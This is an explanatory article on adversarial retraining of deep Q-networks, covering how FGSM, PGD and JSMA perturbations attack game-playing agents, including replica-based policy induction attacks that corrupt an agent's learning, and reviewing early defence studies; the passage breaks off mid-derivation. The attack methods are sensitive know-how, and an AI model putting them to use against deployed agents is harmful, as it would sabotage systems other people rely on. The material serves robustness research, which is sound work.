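# Early adversarial retraining of deep Q-networks on gradient-perturbed observations

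## Deep Q-networks and the attacks on what they see

Adversarial retraining is a way of hardening a game-playing or control agent that already performs well. Developers keep training the agent while an attack makes small, deliberate changes to the images or sensor readings it receives. Many of the agents in the early experiments were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much future reward each available action leads to. Several research groups tried the method between 2017 and 2019. Their agents often recovered their scores when the attack hit only some of the frames, but later tests with stronger attacks found little of the promised resistance. The idea came from image classification, where training on attacked images had already worked to a degree, but a DQN learns quite differently from an image classifier, even though the two look similar.

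### How a deep Q-network learns

Reinforcement learning deals with an agent that acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which for a video game means everything in the console's memory. The agent does not get the state. It gets an *observation*, such as the picture on the screen, chooses an *action*, and then receives a number called the reward, along with the next observation. Its aim is a high *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

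$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, for example 0.99. The attacks exploit the difference between state and observation. If an attacker alters the image of a Pong match that the agent receives, the ball in the match still moves as before, but the agent loses the point because it moved its paddle in response to a false image.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. The network learned from the screen, the score and the signal that a game had ended. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The design was the same for every game, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

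Mnih and colleagues converted each 210×160 colour frame to an 84×84 greyscale image and stacked the last four, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network's input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a layer of 256 units turn these numbers into one output per action, with 4 to 18 actions depending on the game.

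Each output is an estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. Here $s$ stands for the stack of frames, which is the network's only input. The literature often writes $s$ for both state and observation, which causes problems only when someone attacks the observation. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

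Nobody can supply the correct Q-values to train on. What DQN training uses in their place is an identity that the true values obey, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. The training program reads the right-hand side of that identity off the network's own estimates and uses the result as a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

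This is a *bootstrapped* target. Suppose the agent receives no reward, and the estimate for its best next action is 2.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1.98. If the network had predicted 1.5, training raises the prediction slightly. This may well be the wrong direction, because the 2.0 was only an estimate too.

In full, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the stack $s$ and usually takes the highest-valued action $a$. Some of the time it picks at random, to explore. Mnih and colleagues lowered the random share from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
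2. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new frame, which gives the next stack $s'$. In training, every positive reward counts as 1 and every negative one as −1, whatever the game's own scoring.
3. The agent stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a *replay buffer*. In the 2013 experiments this held the most recent million frames.
4. The training program draws a batch of old transitions at random from the buffer (32 at a time in 2013). For each it computes the target $y$ with the *target network*, an older copy of the DQN whose weights are $\theta^-$.
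5. It adjusts the DQN's current weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.
6. At fixed intervals it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

The 2015 version of DQN has a separate target network, whereas the 2013 pseudocode computes the target from the network's current weights. Both the target network and the replay buffer exist because the basic method is unstable. Successive frames are nearly alike, and the agent's own behaviour determines which frames it collects, so a small change in the values can change the kind of data it trains on. For example, if the best action switches from left to right, the data soon come from the right-hand side of the screen. Random draws from a large buffer smooth this out. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's account of the 2015 system, reports that disabling replay made performance severely worse.

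The target network addresses a different problem. Without it, every update to the weights also moves the target the weights are supposed to approach. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, removed it from a related algorithm and found that learning became very poor in many of their simulated physics tasks. In their view, a slowly changing target brings the problem closer to supervised learning, where, as Mnih and colleagues had noted, the targets are fixed before learning begins. The target still moves, however, and this becomes a bigger problem once an attacker can influence it.

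Four other algorithms recur in the experiments. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which learns a policy (a probability for each action) and an estimate of how good the current situation is. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel instead of using a replay buffer as DQN does. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which also learns a policy and limits how far each update can shift the action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gets a similar effect more simply by removing the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow band. DDPG (Lillicrap and colleagues) keeps DQN's replay buffer and target networks but adds a second network that outputs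 a continuous action, such as the torque on a joint.

### Turning a classifier attack on a DQN

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the attack that most of the early retraining work used, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from an input $x$, a label $y$ and the loss $J$ that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on that label:

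$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. This ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any input value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one step of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

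Computing this gradient directly requires *white-box* access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, but can compute the perturbation on another network trained for the same task and hope that it transfers to the target.

For a photograph of a cat the label is "cat". A frame of Pong has no label, and a DQN's outputs are values, which need not be positive or add up to one. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round both obstacles. They passed the Q-values through a softmax, the standard function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities,

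$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

and they used the network's own highest-valued action, $a^*$, as the label. The loss is then $J = -\log p(a^* \mid x)$. They needed the softmax because a DQN simply picks the maximum, and a tiny change in the input almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient of the bare choice is zero nearly everywhere. The softmax serves only to construct the attack. During play the agent goes on picking the maximum.

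Working out the gradient of this loss shows what the attack does:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\left(\nabla_x Q(x,b) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)\right)$$

The attack raises the values of the other actions relative to the preferred one, especially those whose values were already close. The formula doesn't include the reward the agent will lose. If the second-best action is almost as good as the preferred one, a successful attack reduces the agent's reward very little, and if the agent was about to choose a bad action, the attack might even help. FGSM is therefore a fairly weak adversary against a DQN, and taking only one step weakens it further.

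That it works so well anyway has a lot to do with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues made the argument for a linear model, and it carries over to the gap between two actions. Let each value be a weighted sum of the pixels, and let the weights for the two actions differ by 0.01 per pixel on average, ignoring sign. FGSM moves every pixel in whichever direction narrows the gap, so that all the small contributions add up:

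$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 \approx 1.13$$

Changing each pixel's brightness by one step, which no human player would notice, shifts the gap between the two values by about 1.13. That is more than the largest reward the network learns from, since DQN training clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Random noise of the same size barely changes the gap because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weight differences were exactly 0.01, random signs would typically shift the gap by about 0.007, smaller by a factor of 168 (the square root of 28,224).

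A real DQN is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the reasoning to hold, and the success of FGSM supported their argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on image classifiers and found it false as stated. An image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The figure of 1.13 is therefore best taken as an indication of scale, which explains why many tiny changes can matter but does not predict what any particular network will do.

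The bending also explains why an attacker can gain by taking several steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM move with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit, so the total change stays within the same budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test for image classifiers. They ran it from as many as 100,000 random points near a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. On a DQN, PGD can use the same softmax loss as FGSM. It then searches more thoroughly for a perturbation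 that changes the action, but like FGSM it does not take reward into account.

### The first attacks on game-playing agents

The first demonstration on DQNs, in January 2017, targeted agents that were still learning. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, assumed an attacker who can change the pixels of a Pong game but not its score. The attacker trains a replica of the victim's network and uses it to craft a small change to the next observation $s'$ that makes the target network assign its highest value to an action the attacker chooses. That value then enters the bootstrapped target the victim learns from. Behzadan and Munir confirmed that DQNs are vulnerable to FGSM-type perturbations and that these transfer from one DQN to another. They also doubted that adversarial training, as then applied to classifiers, would be a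 sufficient defence.

Huang and colleagues followed in February with a broader study of fully trained agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, TRPO and A3C, all using the network architecture of the 2013 DQN. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept at most three, dropping any that scored below 80% of the best score. Each agent then played ten games while FGSM altered its observations, and they compared its average score with its score on unaltered observations. These two numbers, the *attacked score* and the *clean score*, are the basic measurements in nearly all later work.

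They also tested three ways of limiting the perturbation's size. Ordinary FGSM limits the change to each pixel (an ℓ∞ constraint). A second version limits the perturbation's overall length (ℓ2) and changes pixels in proportion to their gradients. A third limits the sum of all the changes (ℓ1) and concentrates them on the most influential pixels. At ε = 0.001, that sum is about 28, enough to switch about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. In Pong, the most effective ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

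All the agents were vulnerable. In many cases, an ordinary FGSM attack with a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. For a given ε, the ℓ1 version did the most damage. DQN agents were often the easiest to disrupt, especially under ordinary FGSM on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness step, so the attacked frame is identical to the original when stored as an 8-bit image, as Huang and colleagues noted. An attacker would therefore have to change the numbers inside the agent's software after the conversion from pixels, and someone with that access could probably find easier ways to do harm. The result is better evidence that the network's decisions are finely balanced than that the attack is dangerous in practice. Attacks through a camera or screen need larger budgets or ℓ1 perturbations, which make a few strong changes.

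The ranking of algorithms also deserves some caution because it rests on one to three agents per game and algorithm, and the DQN and A3C agents came from separate outside codebases. In addition, TRPO and A3C produce action probabilities by design, whereas the DQN attack depends on a softmax that isn't used in training the agent. DQN was more fragile on three of the four games, so the finding is plausible but imprecise.

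Black-box attacks, which used perturbations computed on another agent, did less damage than white-box attacks, and less still when that agent had been trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they lowered scores significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. Huang and colleagues ended by suggesting two others: detecting attacked inputs during play, and adding attacked examples to the training, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done for classifiers.

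### The recipe from image classification

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits on an equal mix of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. They recomputed the attacked images throughout training to target the current weights. Without this training, the same kind of network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.25. With it, the error fell to 17.9%, and accuracy on clean images improved slightly. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the FGSM images.

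Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ to each image that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep even this worst loss low. FGSM approximates the inner maximum crudely, and PGD does so more thoroughly. If the worst loss is small, no permitted change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. In practice PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so this guarantee is a goal of training, but training cannot certify it.

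A digit classifier trained against PGD attacks classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack tested, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same approach reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Accuracy under FGSM was 56.1%, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

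Two observations by Mądry and colleagues bear directly on agents. First, classifiers trained against FGSM at large budgets learned to handle FGSM images but had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against. Second, small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well from clean images. The network used for the main digit results had 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, followed by 1,024 units. The DQN of 2013 had a harder task and a smaller network, with 16 and 32 filters followed by 256 units.

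The formula depends on $y$ remaining the correct label when the attacker changes $x$. This holds for a picture of a seven, which still shows a seven after any change the budget allows. In DQN training, $y$ is replaced by $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$, which the training program computes using a network's value estimate for the next observation, and the attacker may have altered that observation too.

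## Where the perturbed observation enters the learning loop

Whether an attack reaches the bootstrapped target depends on how the developer adds it to the training code. The description "train the agent on attacked frames" does not specify this, and the early studies made different choices, often without stating them. The choice determines what the network learns, so two experiments called adversarial retraining may have little in common.

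### Four entry points

The DQN loop uses observations in three places. The agent looks at one observation, $z$, to choose its action. Later the network predicts the value of that action from a stored observation $x$, and the target network computes the target from a stored next observation $x'$:

$$a = \arg\max_b Q(z, b; \theta), \qquad L = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a'; \theta^-) - Q(x, a; \theta)\right)^2$$

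In ordinary training, $z$ and $x$ are both the true observation $s$, and $x'$ is the true next observation $s'$. In adversarial retraining, the program computes an attacked version $\tilde{s}$ of an observation with attack probability $p$, and can put it in any of these places. The game itself always continues from its true state. This gives four basic procedures:

- *Action only*: the agent chooses its action on $\tilde{s}$, but the program stores the true $s$ and $s'$ and trains on those.
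- *Attacked input*: the program stores $\tilde{s}$ as $x$, so the network learns to predict values from attacked observations.
- *Attacked target*: the program stores $\tilde{s}'$ as $x'$, so the attack changes the number the network learns from.
- *Separate loss*: all three places keep the true observations, and the program adds a second loss that penalises the network for changing its mind under attack.

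An agent that stores whatever it sees combines the first three. Each attacked observation appears in two stored transitions, once as $x'$ and once as $x$. If the program decides independently whether to attack each observation, about 64% of the stored transitions are clean at $p = 0.2$, 32% contain one attacked observation and 4% contain two. At $p = 0.8$, only 4% are clean.

### One transition worked through

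In this example, a Pong agent should move its paddle up because the ball is heading for the top of its side. The values below are invented, and for simplicity the DQN and its target network share them.

| Observation | Value of up | Value of down |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, true | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $\tilde{s}$, attacked | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| $s'$, true, after moving down | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $\tilde{s}'$, attacked | 0.25 | 0.30 |

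Down looks better than up on the attacked observation, so the agent moves down. Nobody scores, so the reward is 0. The paddle is now further from the ball but can still reach it. The discount factor is 0.99.

When the attack affects only the choice of action, the replay buffer stores ($s$, down, 0, $s'$). The target is 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, so training lowers the value of down at $s$ from 0.60 towards 0.495. This corrects an overestimate for a move the agent rarely tried. But the network has not trained on $\tilde{s}$, where it still gives down the highest value.

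With an attacked input, the buffer receives ($\tilde{s}$, down, 0, $s'$). The target is again 0.495, but training now lowers the value of down at $\tilde{s}$, which started at 0.70. Once that value falls below 0.55, the agent chooses up on this attacked frame. This is the closest of the four procedures to training a classifier on attacked images with correct labels, because the input is false but the target still describes the real game. The replay buffer weakens the procedure somewhat, because the program computes the perturbation against the network's weights during play but may replay the transition several hundred thousand frames later, when the perturbation no longer changes the agent's choice.

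To isolate the attack's effect on the target, suppose the agent moved down for some other reason and the buffer receives ($s$, down, 0, $\tilde{s}'$). The attack doesn't move the ball or paddle, but the highest value at $\tilde{s}'$ is 0.30, so the target is 0.297 and training lowers the value of down at $s$ much too far.

An agent under attack does have worse prospects, which might justify a lower target. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives the equation that the values should obey for a given agent and a given attack. The target should use the action the agent chooses on seeing $\tilde{s}'$, but take that action's value at the true $s'$. Here the agent would choose down, which is worth 0.20 at $s'$, so the target would be 0.198 (treating 0.20 as the value under continued attack). The attacked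 target of 0.297 is therefore too low for an agent that will play undisturbed and too high for one that will be attacked. The attack can also raise the target, because FGSM with the softmax loss changes the gaps between action values without controlling whether the highest value rises or falls. If the attack had raised the value of down to 0.80 at $\tilde{s}'$, the target would have been 0.792, and the network would have learned that its mistake was a good move.

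With a separate loss, the ordinary update uses the clean target of 0.495. The program also attacks the replayed observation $s$ afresh, against the current weights. Zhang and colleagues add this penalty for each observation, where $a^*$ is the action the network prefers on the true observation and $B(s)$ is the set of permitted perturbed versions:

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \left[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\right],\; -c\right\}$$

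If $\tilde{s}$ is the worst version the attack finds, down leads up by 0.15, and training raises up's value relative to down's until up leads by $c$. The released code sets $c$ to 1 by default, a much wider lead than the 0.30 on the true observation, so the penalty can distort the values as well as make the choice of action more stable. The penalty also doesn't include the reward, so if the network wrongly preferred down on the true frame, the penalty would train it to make the same mistake on attacked frames.

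### Attacking only the action is a form of exploration

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about the best behaviour from data produced by other behaviour. The target contains the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so a transition is usable however the agent chose its action. DQN already relies on this when it acts at random early in training. An attack that affects only the action replaces some random mistakes with deliberate ones. If the attack fails to change the action, the stored transition is the same as it would be without the attack.

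The mistakes differ from random ones. FGSM with the softmax loss tends to promote an action whose value was already close to the best. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead targeted the action with the lowest estimated value, and said their retraining was meant to make the agent sample its worst trajectories. They tested the retrained controllers on altered physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, and not on attacked observations. This is the natural test for an attack on the action alone. Practice at recovering from bad positions should help with an unfamiliar cart, but it gives little reason to expect the network to respond correctly to false observations.

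The correction may have a small indirect benefit. In the Pong example, it widens the gap between the values of up and down at the true observation from 0.30 to 0.405, and a wider gap is harder to reverse. But the values at $\tilde{s}$ may not move the same way, because the network has never trained there.

### On-policy methods train on what the agent saw

A3C, TRPO and PPO are *on-policy*: they learn from actions that their current policy, or a very recent version of it, has chosen. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, a survey of security problems in the field, describe the usual cycle: the agent collects experience, uses it to estimate how the weights should change, discards it and collects more. In the simplest form the update follows

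$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid z; \theta)\,\left(R - V(z)\right)$$

where π gives the probability of each action, $R$ is the return that followed and $V$ is the network's estimate of how good the situation was. The observation in this formula has to be the one on which the agent acted. If the agent saw an attacked frame, the attacked frame is the training input. Suppose that $V(\tilde{s})$ was 0.70 and the return after moving down was 0.495. The difference is −0.205, so the update makes down less likely on that attacked frame. A developer who put the true frame into the formula would be adjusting the policy for an observation on which it had not chosen the action, and the estimate would need a correction to remain valid.

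On-policy training also avoids much of the problem with the target. The return consists largely of rewards the agent received while under attack, although A3C still adds a bootstrapped estimate at the end of each short rollout. Since the program soon discards its samples, it always trains on recent attacks.

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an A3C agent on Pong until it had achieved the optimal reward for a number of episodes. They then continued training it with FGSM perturbations or random noise on every frame until it played well again, froze it and tested it. By contrast, the DQNs in Behzadan and Munir's *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) recovered when the attack perturbed 20% or 40% of observations, but not when it perturbed 80% or all of them. A3C learns from on-policy data and DQN from replayed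 data, which could explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different networks and perturbation budgets, and neither isolated the cause.

### Attacks meant to ruin learning

An attacker can use the same changes to the training loop to make the agent fail, as in Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack of January 2017. The attacker uses a replica of the victim's network to perturb each next observation $s'$ in favour of a chosen action. A separate DQN, trained beforehand to lose by using the reversed score, chooses that action. The replica starts with random weights and trains on each altered transition before the victim sees $s'$, which keeps the replica close to the victim's network.

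The victim computes its target from the altered observation, acts on it at the next step, and stores it as an input. The attacker needs to know the victim's reward function and roughly how often the victim updates its target network, but not the victim's weights.

Behzadan and Munir used a version of Pong written in Python, in which the agent could move up, move down or stand still. They crafted the perturbations with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which alters a few influential pixels. The attacked agent quickly earned less reward than an unattacked one and kept losing for the rest of the run. They had chosen JSMA after testing it and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on 100 recorded observations at each of several stages of training. FGSM's success rate at inducing a chosen action fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training, while JSMA succeeded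 every time. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also worked on a second network, so an attacker can craft them on a replica of the victim's network.

Behzadan and Munir pointed out that the attack grows stronger as the victim explores less at random, because the victim then takes the induced action more reliably. They suggested increasing exploration again whenever performance drops. In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), they tested a related idea, NoisyNet, which explores by adding learned noise to the network's weights. Ordinary DQNs deteriorated under the training-time attack in all three games. The NoisyNet agents deteriorated less, and in Assault hardly at all. These results are suggestive at best, because the study used only two models of each kind per game.

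Retraining as a defence differs from such attacks mainly in who controls the perturbation and how they judge the outcome. A developer knows the weights, usually starts from an agent that already plays well, chooses $p$ and can return to a saved copy if training goes wrong. An attacker succeeds if the agent ends up playing badly, whereas a defence succeeds only if the trained agent keeps its score when attacked at test time. A score that recovers during training is evidence of resilience rather than of this test-time robustness.

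The literature does not clearly separate training-time attacks from retraining as a defence. In their December 2017 study, Behzadan and Munir called the procedure a training-time attack, then tested the resulting agents as hardened ones. Their survey lists Kos and Song's retraining, which was a defence, among the training-time attacks. It also usefully distinguishes *injection*, which adds experiences that shift the mix in the buffer, from *modification*, which alters the contents of real experiences. Perturbing the observation only when the agent chooses an action resembles injection, since every stored transition really happened. Perturbing the inputs or targets used in the learning update is modification.

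### Which procedure the early studies used

Pattanaik and colleagues give pseudocode for double DQN (a variant in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value) and for DDPG. In both, the agent chooses its action based on the attacked observation, the environment moves on from the true state, and the next line calls for an ordinary update. The attacked observation appears only in the choice of action, which suggests that the attack affects only the action. But this is an interpretation, because the pseudocode doesn't specify which observation goes into the replay buffer.

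Behzadan and Munir's December 2017 paper contains no pseudocode, but it describes an attacker who alters each observation before the agent receives it. It also explains the agents' recovery by the number of perturbed experiences in the replay buffer, an explanation that works only if the buffer holds perturbed observations. The attack therefore probably entered in all three places. The instructions for *rl-attack*, the code released with the paper, include settings for the type of attack and its probability, but they do not specify which observation the program stores.

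This uncertainty affects how to read later tests. Zhang and colleagues' paper gives "putting adversarial states into the replay buffer" as an example of naive adversarial training, but the adversarial training option in their released DQN training program, *train.py*, uses the attacked observation to choose the action and then stores the true one. As a baseline, they used a DQN trained with half its frames under attack, attributed the method to Behzadan and Munir, and found that it failed against PGD. If they produced that baseline with this option, the failure is evidence about training in which the attack affects only the choice of action, and weaker evidence about the procedure that Behzadan and Munir seem to have used.

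Zhang and colleagues describe two other early approaches. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues combined an FGSM-based attack with a policy gradient method on simple control tasks, where the perturbed observations would normally be the training inputs. Fischer and colleagues (2019) used a DQN's chosen actions as labels and trained a second network to imitate them under attack, so the hardening step doesn't use a bootstrapped target.

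The table sets out the design of the other early experiments, including the two that tested attacks on learning and not a defence.

| Study | Algorithm | Task | Attack during training | Entry point | Attack probability $p$ | Began from a converged agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, January 2017 (attack on learning) | DQN | Pong | JSMA towards a chosen action, computed on a replica | Action, input and target | 1 | No |
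| Kos and Song, May 2017 | A3C | Pong | FGSM (budgets 0.001 and 0.005) or random noise | Training input, on-policy | 1 | Yes |
| Pattanaik and colleagues, December 2017 | Double DQN; DDPG | Cart-pole and Mountain Car; Hopper and Half-Cheetah | Gradient-based, towards the lowest-valued action | Probably action only | 1 | Yes |
| Behzadan and Munir, December 2017 | DQN, with random or NoisyNet exploration | Breakout and Pong | FGSM (budget 0.004) | Probably action, input and target | 0.2 to 1 | At or near convergence |
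| Behzadan and Munir, June 2018 (attack on learning) | DQN, with random or NoisyNet exploration | Enduro, Assault and "Blackout" (presumably Breakout) | FGSM (budget 1/255), computed on a replica | Action, input and target | Apparently 1 | After convergence had begun |

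## Recovery when only some frames are attacked

An attacker who has to intercept every frame before it reaches the agent will probably miss some. In their December 2017 paper, Behzadan and Munir therefore studied attacks they called *noncontiguous*, in which the attack probability $p$ is below 1. Theirs was the only early retraining experiment to compare several values of $p$, and whether their DQNs recovered depended on $p$. The threshold between recovery and failure was later argued to be 50%, but neither the mathematics in that argument nor the experiments support that figure.

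Behzadan and Munir distinguished *resilience*, the ability to recover from an attack, from *robustness*, the ability to keep functioning under perturbation. They judged resilience by the agent's score while training continued under attack, and robustness by attacking the finished agent. An agent can have one without the other. At $p = 0.2$, four frames in five are clean, so an agent might regain most of its score by playing well on those and recovering from its occasional mistakes. It would then be resilient without having learned to respond correctly to attacked frames, and its score would collapse if every frame were attacked.

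### Four attack rates on Breakout and Pong

Behzadan and Munir used the 2015 DQN network on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. They trained each agent on clean frames until its average score was at or near its best, then switched on the attack and kept training. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.004, computed from the agent's current weights. They ran it at $p$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and tracked the average score over the latest 100 episodes.

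At attack rates of 0.2 and 0.4, scores in both games fell almost steadily to a minimum, then climbed back towards their earlier level. At 0.8 and 1.0, the agents did not recover within the span of Behzadan and Munir's experiments, which doesn't rule out recovery over a longer run. The text of the paper doesn't give the length of the runs. Example commands in their released code allow 200 million training steps, but the runs in the paper may have been shorter.

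They then tested the agents without any attack. Those trained at 0.2 and 0.4 played almost as well as the original agent, but those trained at 0.8 and 1.0 played far worse. So the heavier attacks had ruined the agents' play on clean frames they used to handle well. False targets or too little clean practice would explain this better than the difficulty of the attacked frames.

In the other test, FGSM altered every observation, again with a budget of 0.004. The retrained agents scored higher than agents that had never trained under attack. For agents retrained at an attack rate of 0.2 or 0.4, this test was harder than training because it left no clean frames on which to recover. The improvement is therefore evidence of robustness as well as resilience, but only against the attack used in retraining. Its size is hard to judge because the paper only plots the scores and doesn't give a table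 or say how many runs were repeated.

Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey makes the result sound stronger. They wrote that under test-time attack the recovered agents performed almost as well as "the unperturbed agents". The original paper uses "almost as well" to describe play on clean frames, and claims only that retraining helped under attack. The original claim is safer to rely on.

### Explaining the fall and the recovery

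Behzadan and Munir called the lowest point of each run a phase transition. The term usually means an abrupt change when some quantity crosses a critical value, which would fit a threshold in $p$ better than a turning point in time. They attributed the turning point to the replay buffer. The buffer contains only clean experience when the attack starts, so random batches at first contain few attacked observations and the network learns little about them. Once the buffer holds a "critical mass" of attacked experience, the batches represent the attack well enough for the agent to adapt.

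This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The buffer accumulates attacked observations four times as fast at $p = 0.8$ as at $p = 0.2$. If a critical mass of them were enough for recovery, the agents at 0.8 should have recovered first, but they never did. Something else must have prevented it, such as a shortage of clean experience or the number of false targets.

Varying the size of the replay buffer would also have tested the explanation more directly. The attacked share of the buffer rises until new transitions have overwritten all the old ones, then levels off. A buffer half the size levels off in half the time, so if the buffer's contents control the turning point, it should come earlier with a smaller buffer. Behzadan and Munir did not report such a comparison.

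They did compare two ways of exploring. *ε-greedy* exploration is the ordinary DQN method of occasional random actions, here with a small probability ε that has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. In *NoisyNet*, each weight in the network's final layers has the form

$$w = \mu + \sigma \xi$$

where ξ is random noise that the program redraws repeatedly, and training adjusts both μ and σ. The agent always takes the highest-valued action, but the noise changes which action that is. Training can reduce σ where the noise doesn't help.

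At $p$ = 0.2 and 0.4, the ε-greedy agents lost less performance, while the NoisyNet agents began to recover after fewer training iterations. Behzadan and Munir took this as a sign that ε-greedy exploration is more robust and NoisyNet more resilient. Under constant attack at test time, the ε-greedy agents scored higher in every case. Behzadan and Munir suggested that these agents had seen a wider variety of attacked frames because they took longer to begin recovering. But an agent that recovers early keeps seeing attacked frames until training ends, so this explanation works only if training stopped soon after each agent recovered. Behzadan and Munir didn't specify whether it did, and they left the explanation for later work to test.

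Behzadan and Munir's later results reverse the ranking. As they report in the survey, their 2018 study of NoisyNet on three Atari games found that NoisyNet agents were more resistant to FGSM at test time than ε-greedy agents. Those agents had not been retrained, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, there is no good reason to expect either exploration method to produce more robust agents in general.

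### The argument for a limit of one half

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, asked how much clean experience an agent needs. They assumed that an adversary perturbs each observation with probability $p$ and that every perturbation changes the agent's action. A *state-neutral* adversary may induce any other action, while a *targeted* one induces the action with the lowest estimated value. They derived the limit only for the state-neutral adversary.

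When the adversary attacks only some frames, the replay buffer contains both clean transitions, which lead from $s$ to the true next observation $s'$, and attacked transitions, which lead from $s$ to a perturbed next observation $\tilde{s}'$. These definitions follow the paper's formulas. Its text instead describes an attacked transition as one that *begins* with a perturbed observation, and this discrepancy affects the limit.

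The argument concerns the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the bootstrapped target and the network's current estimate. Let $V(s)$ be the value the network assigns to situation $s$ under its current policy. Let $P(s)$ be the chance that a random draw from the buffer gives a transition beginning with $s$, and $P_{\text{att}}(s)$ the part of that chance that comes from attacked transitions. Behzadan and Hsu write the expected error as

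$$P_{\text{att}}(s)\left[r + \gamma V(\tilde{s}')\right] + \left(P(s) - P_{\text{att}}(s)\right)\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

The attacked transitions add a bias, because $V(\tilde{s}')$ generally differs from $V(s')$. Behzadan and Hsu want this bias to shrink as training proceeds. For that, they argue, the chance of drawing a clean transition that begins with $s$ must rise from each training iteration $i$ to the next:

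$$P^{\text{clean}}_{i+1}(s) > P^{\text{clean}}_{i}(s)$$

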